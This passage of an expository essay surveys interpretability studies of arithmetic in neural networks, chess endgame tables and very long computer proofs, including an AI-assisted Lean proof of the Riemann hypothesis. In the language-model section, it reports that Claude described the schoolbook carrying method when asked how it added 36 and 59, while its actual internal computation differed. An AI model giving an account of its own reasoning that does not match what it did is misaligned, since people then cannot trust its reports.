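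Few people would think of adding whole numbers with cosines, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found similar periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the network's random starting weights. That choice is therefore partly accidental, and two networks can look very different inside but still add in the same way.

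### The pizza method

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported what seemed to be a second method in closely related networks. These networks also put the numbers on circles, but they take the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding the angles.

On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7 o'clock. The point halfway between 12 and 2 lies towards 1 o'clock, and so does the one between 11 and 3. All these pairs add up to 2, and all their midpoints lie on the line that joins 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. This is like asking which slice of a pizza an olive is on. The score is

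$$\text{score}(c) = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \, \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 9 and 5 it is 0.5, so the right answer scores half as much as with the clock method. For numbers on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, so every answer scores 0. Networks make up for this by using several circles. One network got only 33% of sums right when the researchers left it one circle, but 91% with three.

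The clock method has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the part that moves information between tokens. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. Networks tended to use the pizza method when their attention was weak and the clock method when it was strong. In one network with weak attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, while the clock formula explained 75%.

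In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two different methods. They examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that its first layer of neurons after the attention step arranged the pairs of numbers in the same disc as the pizza network's. They found the same similarity across hundreds of trained networks and conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. If they are right, the explanation of even the best-known decoded network was wrong about the middle of the computation, although nobody disputes the circles at the start or the peak at the right answer.

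*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as versions of one strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 113 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors like these, the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that fits the groups on all the circles. This strategy needs only a few more circles when the clock gets much bigger, and the trained networks followed that pattern.

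So one task can have several solutions at one level of detail and a single solution at a more abstract level. This makes it hard to use these networks as evidence about whether all learners converge, but people can understand the solutions at both levels.

Something stranger is more likely to turn up in the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others used lines or twisted three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future study. Their cutoff was strict, so many of these networks may have had slightly untidy circles, and McCracken and colleagues report that the strategy they describe fits networks with up to four layers. An unexamined network may still work differently from the examined ones.

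### Two explanations of one network

Researchers can also find a plausible explanation that is wrong. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks that combine two shuffles of a short list into one. Five items can be arranged in 120 orders, so there are 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The researchers concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the two matrices.

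Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. In their account, groups of neurons check simple facts about the result, such as whether the second item ends up in the fourth position. With five items there are 25 such facts, which together determine the shuffle. Other groups check different facts, such as whether the shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. They showed that this account also predicts most of the patterns that had suggested matrices.

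They then changed the network in ways that should have different effects depending on which account is right. Neurons in this network normally output zero whenever their total input is negative. In one test, they made the neurons output the absolute value of the input instead. On their account, only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, so the network should work at least as well after this change. Its errors shrank, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

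Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier accounts had missed part of the structure. They also proposed a stricter test of understanding: someone who understands the network should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than running it on all 14,400 pairs. Their account gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The earlier accounts alone gave no useful guarantee. For the remaining 55%, the explanation may be incomplete or the networks may be noisier.

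A familiar mathematical idea can closely match a network's activity without being what the network computes. Anyone who examines that activity to find alien abstractions, or to rule them out, could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, alongside everything else they learn. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced some of the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, mapped which features influenced which, and checked the important links by changing the features in the original model.

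To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at once. One estimates the sum by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other finds the exact last digit by combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers found no sign of that method, only the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned its own method of adding. A person who relied on the model's explanation would not have learned how the model adds, even though the method it described is correct.

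The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also shows how a simple concept can look alien. It is active in tables of astronomical measurements, spreadsheets of costs, and academic citations, which seem unrelated until someone works out the additions involved. In one citation, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year, 1995. That is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

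Other language models use circles, much like the small networks. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix. A simple helix is like a spiral staircase. If each turn has ten steps, the direction you face gives the last digit of a number and your height gives its rough size. They propose that the models add by the clock method, and checked this by changing the helix inside the models.

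Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer, do the addition for ordinary numbers, days and months. Knowing the shape of the model's representation was not enough to work out this method, because the model represents the months on a circle and an observer would naturally guess that it moves halfway round.

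*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of this work by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the model uses several circles together to represent a number. It represents 17 as 1 on a circle of two positions, 2 on a circle of five, 7 on a circle of ten, and 17 on a circle of a hundred. The largest circle is imprecise because 17 is very close to 16 and 18 on it, and the smaller circles probably help to separate them. This is similar to the rough and exact paths in Claude. The researchers call their account incomplete because they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to change the model's answers.

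Research on counting has found something similar. In text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to predict where each line will break. It receives tokens instead of letters, so it has to track how many characters are in the line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model encodes the count as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions of its activations, and it encodes the line width similarly. Attention rotates one curve relative to the other so that they match when the line is nearly full. The model then starts a new line if the next word won't fit.

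A dictionary of features splits this curve into separate features for different ranges of the count, so one familiar quantity can look like many oddly specific features.

### Fractured and entangled representations

All these cases might give too optimistic a picture. In 2025, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argued in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training may produce representations that have no tidy explanation. They call such representations fractured, because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other.

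Their evidence comes from pairs of small networks that draw the same picture by taking a pixel's position and outputting its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site bred new variations from them. The researchers trained the other in the usual way to reproduce the finished image. In one pair, both networks draw nearly the same skull, but changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or close one eye. Similar changes to the conventionally trained network mostly distort the picture in ways that make no sense.

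The experiment shows that a network can produce perfect output even when its internal structure is disorganised. It is weaker evidence about large models, which the paper discusses only as a hypothesis. Learning that a mouth can open doesn't help a network that only has to draw one skull. Picbreeder's visitors, however, kept choosing networks whose variations looked interesting, which favours networks that vary in meaningful ways.

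The addition networks suggest that training can also make a network more orderly when it has to handle new cases. Nanda and colleagues found that the memorised answers disappeared after the circular method formed, because training penalised large weights and the circular method needed smaller ones. Without that penalty or something similar, the network never generalised. Llama also shows the opposite of a fractured representation, since it uses the same 28 neurons to add days, months and numbers when it could have learned to add each separately.

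Other findings are closer to what Kumar and colleagues describe. The pizza networks run several imperfect copies of one method in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues found that many rules of thumb contributed to Claude's answer to one medical question, some more clinically sound than others. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this reliance on many mechanisms at once is a real difference from human thought. Large models probably contain both kinds of representation, and nobody has measured how much of each.

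A fractured representation could consist entirely of concepts that people can grasp. Its pieces might all be simple but have no short summary, so someone who understood a hundred of them still couldn't predict the next.

### Which networks people manage to decode

Researchers count a network as decoded only when they can follow the method it uses. Any network that used a method people can't follow would remain unsolved. A list of successes therefore shows that people can understand some of what networks learn, but not how much.

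Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they explain only a small fraction of what the model does. They call their published examples a biased sample. Known gaps in the method could explain the failures without any strange concepts being involved. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, and it leaves part of each calculation in error terms that nobody can interpret.

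So far, the decoded networks also perform only tasks that people can already do, although alien abstractions would matter most in tasks that people can't do. Stander and colleagues say they had the advantages of a small network, a task that mathematicians had already studied in depth, and the ability to test every possible input, but they still found the work difficult and the result surprising. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods.

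In most of these cases, the researchers also knew the right mathematics before they started. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, points out that people could decode the addition network only because they recognised Fourier analysis, the technique of breaking a pattern into waves. Goodfire similarly says that it would not have found Llama's addition neurons without earlier work on circular representations of numbers. To someone who had never learned about sines and cosines, the weights of the addition network would have looked like noise. A network that relied on mathematics nobody has invented yet might also look like noise to today's researchers, even if people could learn that mathematics once someone had worked it out.

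## Chess endgame tables and computer proofs too long to read

A network's weights might look like noise because researchers lack the right mathematics, or because the network's method is too long to follow. Chess endgame tables and very long computer proofs help distinguish these explanations, because people struggle to understand them even though their results are certainly correct and anyone can inspect every step.

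### How a computer solves an endgame

An endgame table lists every possible position with a given set of pieces, along with the result of perfect play from each. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate. For king and rook against a lone king, it starts with every legal arrangement of the three pieces and marks those in which the lone king is checkmated. It then marks the positions in which the stronger side can checkmate in one move. Next it marks positions in which every legal move by the lone king leads to a win in one, then positions from which the stronger side can reach those, and so on. When a pass finds nothing new, the unmarked positions are draws. The longest win in this ending takes 16 moves.

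The complete tables for up to seven pieces, including the kings, cover more than 400 trillion positions. Someone who looked at one position per second would need over 13 million years to see them all. The set that researchers at Moscow State University computed in 2012 takes up about 140 terabytes. The longest forced win with seven pieces, with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight, takes 549 moves. Partial tables for eight pieces contain longer wins.

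The program needs only the rules of chess and the procedure above. Like the table that solves a Rubik's cube, the chess tables therefore hold a vast number of facts but no concepts.

### Moves that follow no plan

In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet the computer scientist Ken Thompson that he could win with a queen against a rook within 50 moves. Thompson had built a table of perfect play for this endgame, and Browne played against it. Textbooks treated the endgame as a routine win and advised the defender to keep the rook beside the king. The table's moves often took the rook far away, and Browne failed to win from a position that takes 31 moves with perfect play. After a few weeks of study, he learned to beat this unfamiliar defence, winning from another position on the fiftieth move.

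Study helps much less with the longest wins. In the 1990s Lewis Stiller computed an ending with rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to reach a decisive capture. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would play it no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. He wrote that following the moves was like "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but you don't understand one word". The full justification for a move is the whole tree of possible replies to it, and nobody has found a shorter one.

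John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, made the most serious attempt to derive rules from the tables. He wrote three books, starting with *Secrets of Rook Endings* (1992), mostly about endings with five pieces or fewer. He searched the tables for positions in which only one move keeps the win, and for positions in which whoever has to move would rather pass. These positions help show where a plausible rule fails. He then looked for patterns that a player could remember.

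He made a lot of progress with rook and pawn against rook, but his book on that one ending runs to more than 300 pages, and its rules have many exceptions. For the hardest endings without pawns, he could identify stages of the win and positions to aim for, but could explain much less about the moves in between. His rules put the tables into human terms and are far shorter, but they lose some accuracy.

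A table doesn't need concepts because it stores every answer. A network that played these endings perfectly with far fewer stored numbers would have to exploit regularities in the endings, and Nunn might have missed some of these regularities.

### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a shared border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this result, known as the four-colour theorem, in 1976 with the help of a computer.

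The proof of the four colour theorem has a simple plan. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the one with the fewest regions. If one of its regions has only three neighbours, shrink that region to nothing. The smaller map needs only four colours. When you put the region back, its neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one free. The original map didn't need five colours, so the smallest counterexample can't contain such a region. Appel and Haken found well over a thousand larger arrangements of regions, at least one of which the smallest counterexample would have to contain. A computer then ruled out every arrangement. People can follow the plan, but nobody could realistically check all the cases by hand.

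A proof is surveyable if a person can read through it and keep the whole of it in mind. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that Wittgenstein required only that people be able to recognise and reproduce a proof, not that it be short or easy.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematical knowledge is. Until then, mathematicians had accepted a theorem because somebody could survey its proof. Nobody has surveyed Appel and Haken's cases, and people accept that step because a computer checked it. Like an experiment, this evidence depends on the equipment working properly, in this case the hardware and the program. Tymoczko reasoned that either the theorem still lacks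 a proof or mathematics now includes knowledge that rests partly on experience, and he accepted the second.

Tymoczko also imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. At first people can check Simon's proofs, which always turn out to be right. Later his proofs become too long to check, and mathematicians start to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although we have better grounds for trusting the computer.

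Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. He argued that people need it to check a proof, and that a computer gives them another way to check. The same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that anyone who accepts such a proof is trusting whoever did the arithmetic. If so, the reliance on trust that Tymoczko found in computer proofs was already part of mathematics, though in a less extreme form.

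Later work supports Teller on the question of trust. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four colour theorem in a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs as code. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step against fixed logical rules. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians decide that a proof is correct, says this answered the doubt about Appel and Haken's special-purpose program. But the kernel's check doesn't provide a short reason why four colours are enough, so it doesn't help people understand the theorem.

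### Two hundred terabytes about whole numbers

An even longer proof uses only school mathematics. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that one cannot colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

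There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. The researchers used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce these to about a trillion cases, and a supercomputer ruled out all of them in two days. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, and a person reading 25 characters a second would need about 250,000 years to finish it. A teenager could follow any one step, but nobody knows why the limit is 7,825.

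People have also written proofs that use only human concepts but are too long for any one person to read. According to Fukui, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of symmetry) is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. In 1983, mathematicians announced that it was complete, but one case remained open until 2004, when two mathematicians settled it in a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

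### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. As Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, puts it, nobody can predict where the next prime will be from the ones before, but one can predict how common primes are on average. A standard formula, li(x), estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number, π(x), is 78,498. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on this error:

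$$|\pi(x) - \operatorname{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \qquad \text{for } x \ge 2657$$

At a million the limit is about 550, and the actual error is about 130.

Riemann's original version concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the primes fluctuate. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the critical line, a vertical line in the complex plane.

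On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a similar statement about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, in 175,187 files. Fukui reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous, unreadable document.

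The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly this statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

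None of this required anyone to read the argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years.

### How the proof shrank

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. He ran six kernels on the compact edition, and all of them accepted it. Reading that edition at ten seconds a line would take between five and six working weeks, although understanding a line of dense code usually takes far longer.

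In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) investigated where the other lines had gone by comparing a version based on the readable edition with one that volunteers had tidied up from the original. The proof had been almost completely rewritten. Deleting everything in the tidied version that the main theorems don't depend on would have shortened it by only 2.8%. Only 47 of the new version's 26,018 definitions and intermediate results matched one in the tidied version in name and statement, and nine of those were fixed in advance as part of the task. The new version had about one thirty-third as many definitions and intermediate results, and their average length hardly changed.

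The proof was therefore long largely because of how it was first written. Takamatsu and colleagues warn that two different texts can contain the same mathematics, so they can't say why the rewrite was so much shorter. If a few general results replaced thousands of special cases, those results would be concepts in the sense used here, which is reusable ways of grouping cases. It would then be worth checking whether mathematicians already had names for them.

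A formal proof by an AI model can be enormous even when the theorem has a proof that people can read. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor on one gap. The two papers containing the proof fill a single issue of a journal, and experts understand the proof well. Fukui reports that the formal proof of the theorem that Claude completed in September 2026 was more than thirteen million lines long.

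### What people understand of the Riemann proof so far

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes the argument as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate concerns a weighted sum over primes, $G(x)$, which measures how far the primes depart from their expected pattern. For every small number $\varepsilon$, one can find such a sum that stays under a ceiling throughout certain stretches of the number line:

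$$G(x) \le x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon} \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ from } Y \text{ to } Y^{3/2}$$

These stretches occur no matter how far out one looks. Suppose the zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, say with real part 0.6 instead of 0.5. The sum would then swing by amounts that grow roughly like $x^{0.6}$. When $x$ is a trillion, that is about 16 million, compared with a ceiling of about 1 million for a tiny $\varepsilon$. Far enough out, the sum would exceed the ceiling, so no such zero exists. Because zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, there are none to the left either.

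The hard part is establishing the ceiling, which the proof does with chains of about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts. A theta lift is an established technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. When $x$ is a trillion, the chain has about a million links. Nobody has to write them all out, because one general argument covers chains of every length. Fukui notes that the length of the chain struck Alpöge, an expert. Although the idea surprised him, Alpöge could state it in one line.

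Other early descriptions also suggest familiar tools in an unfamiliar combination. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the argument that amounts to a new branch or style of mathematics. But Zador is not a mathematician, and hardly anyone has studied the proof in depth, so the estimate could still contain a new concept that no one has noticed.

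Rubinstein's own guide to the proof, a 265-page draft dated 22 November, aims to present it in the style of classical number theory. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main estimate, then reduces that estimate to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that needs the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, but it also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. Both accounts explain why the main estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but neither yet fully explains why the estimate is true.

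The proof has attracted wide interest. Takamatsu and colleagues cite a count of at least 89 preprints about it within six days, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it. But according to the notes that came with the shortened proof, no mathematician has read it through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the formalisation of mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

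### An AI proof that people could read at once

At least one important AI proof can be explained in terms that specialists already know. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman posted a preprint showing that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line and are simple, meaning that the function's derivative is not zero there. The previous record was five twelfths. A paper on the same result, signed by Claude, describes the method, which takes a 1973 argument that assumed the Riemann hypothesis and replaces that assumption with an inequality about matrices and a standard theorem of linear algebra.

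Other mathematicians could build on this almost immediately. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Youness Lamzouri from September and a slightly better result by Knausgård from October. Proving a result another way, or improving it, is stronger evidence of understanding than following the original proof line by line.

### Length or unfamiliar concepts

Very long proofs are hard to read even when they contain no unfamiliar concepts. The Pythagorean triples proof contains none, and the plan of the four-colour proof fits in a paragraph. An alien concept would be easier to recognise in a short proof that checkers accept and experts can't follow after months of trying, but none of the AI proofs described here is like that.

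In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in four papers full of new concepts, and most number theorists could not follow it. Fukui recounts that in 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could fix. Mochizuki rejected their reading, and the wider community has not accepted the proof. Without a formal check, people found it hard to tell whether the proof had a gap or they had failed to understand one of its concepts.

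Some short statements can be proved only by proofs far too long for anyone to read. If we could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this, so no such limit can be calculated. Kurt Gödel pointed out the same year that a stronger logical system can make some proofs much shorter, so the minimum length also depends on what one may assume.

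People can often shorten a proof by introducing new ideas. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page, almost complete proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824. A reader of the shorter proof has less to hold in mind but may have to learn more per page. If AI systems shorten their own proofs by inventing concepts, those proofs could be harder to read at first but easier once readers have learned the concepts.

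Formal proofs are also limited as evidence about alien abstractions, because they record only the result of a model's search. Every concept in a Lean proof has an explicit definition that builds on earlier ones, down to the logical foundations. But the model might have used quite different concepts to decide which ideas were worth trying, and those would appear only in its activations, if anywhere.

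### From proof to digestion

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes five stages that turn an open problem into common knowledge. Someone has to generate a proof, verify it and write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it. Finally, the result enters the standard theory of its field, where it is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable.

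AI has sped up generation and verification far more than the rest. In the August 2026 essay, Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. The Riemann proof fitted that description three months later. On the day of its release, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. He ranked a proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow first because it was readable. A proof about the related Navier-Stokes equations was second because it had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof was last because it existed only as code.

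Better writing by AI models would help, but Tao sees a danger in text that is too smooth. When people write up a proof, they leave traces of their difficulties, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers learn from these where to slow down. A polished AI text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

A readable account may also describe a different argument from the one the checker accepted. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier-Stokes equations doesn't match the written proof. Similarly, when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method, which is correct but isn't the one it had used. Anyone who learns the Riemann proof from an AI-written guide should therefore check the guide's steps against the code.

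Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for compelling explanations, as they have traditionally received for new proofs. Proofs earned so much credit because they used to be good evidence that somebody understood something, but they no longer are.

### Whether an unintelligible derivation is a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a derivation nobody understands should not be called a proof. They think proofs are special because they let people believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since readers can in principle check the argument for themselves. For this to work, a proof must be intelligible and shareable. Ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and the usual defence is that they could always be converted into complete formal derivations. This defence treats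 the readable proof as an approximation of an ideal formal one. De Toffoli and Duede want understanding to be the ideal instead.

Fukui takes the opposite view, though he isn't responding to them. He argues that once people have agreed on a formal statement, a kernel can check whether a proof establishes it, without human referees. People still have to choose the right statement beforehand and work out afterwards why it is true. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who had written a long proof to solve a famous problem about magic squares. A reviewer declined to look for the error and suggested formalising the proof in Lean instead. When Fukui did so, he found that it depended on a claim he had never proved.

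Another proof released on 20 November also supports Fukui's position on correctness. Torres recounts that Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, several people had reported problems that AI models had found. A person could in principle read and share Masullo's text, but that had not been enough to establish whether it was right.

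De Toffoli and Duede's point about relying on someone's word is also weaker than it looks. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof, and a sceptic can write a new checker. Accepting that proof therefore requires less trust in other people than accepting the classification of finite simple groups, because no one person can check the work of all the classification's authors.

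Their case is much stronger on what a proof is for. Enayat describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, in which a machine called PYTHIAGORA can decide any properly stated mathematical problem. Rav holds that theorems matter less than the methods and connections people discover while proving them, and the machine's answers would supply none of these. An endgame table does the same for a small part of chess, and Nunn still had to work for years to get rules out of it. The Riemann proof contains more than an answer, because the method is somewhere in the code. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another function needs to know which of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses would still hold, and knowing that the kernel accepted the proof doesn't help with that.

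## How people came to understand counterintuitive science

The Riemann proof is only weeks old, so nobody knows how long mathematicians will take to understand it. Imaginary numbers and quantum mechanics are older examples that gave correct answers before anyone could say what they meant. Students now learn to use both.

### Imaginary numbers

The square of any ordinary number is zero or positive, so a negative number seems to have no square root. In the twelfth century, the Indian mathematician Bhaskara called it absurd to ask for the root of −9. *A Brief Tour Through the History of Complex Numbers* (Arredondo García and Ramírez Maluendas, 2019) describes an earlier case from around 75 AD, when Heron of Alexandria calculated the height of a truncated pyramid that cannot exist. He should have got √(81 − 144), but his book has √(144 − 81), possibly because of a copying error.

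In 1545 Gerolamo Cardano looked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 40. No ordinary pair works, because two numbers with that sum have a product of at most 25. Using algebra, he got 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. If the square of √−15 is −15, these two numbers multiply to 25 + 15, or 40. Cardano wrote of the "mental tortures" involved and saw no use for the result.

Anyone could avoid the torture by saying that Cardano's problem had no solution. Cubic equations took away this excuse. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli studied the equation $x^3 = 15x + 4$. One solution is 4, since 64 = 60 + 4, but the standard formula gives

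$$x = \sqrt[3]{2+\sqrt{-121}} + \sqrt[3]{2-\sqrt{-121}}$$

Bombelli wrote down rules for multiplying with √−1 and used them to show that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. To check the first, multiply out its cube:

$$(2+\sqrt{-1})^3 = 8 + 12\sqrt{-1} - 6 - \sqrt{-1} = 2 + 11\sqrt{-1}$$

This is right because 11√−1 is √−121. When Bombelli added the two roots, the parts with √−1 cancelled and left 4. Anyone could check this ordinary answer, even though he had used numbers that made no sense to reach it.

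Mathematicians used imaginary numbers for more than two centuries without agreeing on what they were. René Descartes coined the word "imaginary" for them in 1637. In his geometry, an imaginary root meant that a line and a circle did not meet, so the construction was impossible. By 1748 Leonhard Euler had published formulas that connect imaginary numbers to sines and cosines, and he later introduced the symbol $i$ for √−1.

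A good picture of imaginary numbers came last, when Caspar Wessel in 1799 and Jean-Robert Argand in 1806 put the ordinary numbers on a horizontal line and the imaginary ones on a vertical line through zero. On this plane, multiplying by −1 gives an arrow a half turn, so the arrow from zero to 3 ends up pointing to −3. Multiplying by $i$ gives an arrow a quarter turn. Two quarter turns make a half turn, so $i \times i = -1$. More generally, multiplying two arrows adds their angles. The plane gave a reason for Bombelli's rules, which had already been enough for calculating. The decoded addition network adds angles with the same arithmetic.

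Even a clear explanation of complex numbers took decades to spread. The University of South Florida's *Article 4 Complex Numbers* calls Wessel's explanation excellent, but Carl Friedrich Gauss found in 1831, 286 years after Cardano's work, that the theory was still unknown. Gauss himself had written in 1825 that the true nature of √−1 was elusive. Cut the Knot's *Remarks on the History of Complex Numbers* says that he greatly increased acceptance of complex numbers by using them to study whole numbers. A student today may see the complex plane in the first lesson, do a page of exercises, and never struggle with the idea as Cardano did.

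### Quantum mechanics

Physicists went from the first paper on quantum mechanics to a standard textbook in five years. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg stopped trying to describe the path of an electron in an atom and worked with tables of numbers instead. His colleague Max Born recognised these tables as matrices, which mathematicians had studied since the 1850s. The order in which one multiplies matrices can matter, and for position $x$ and momentum $p$ it does:

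$$xp - px = i\hbar$$

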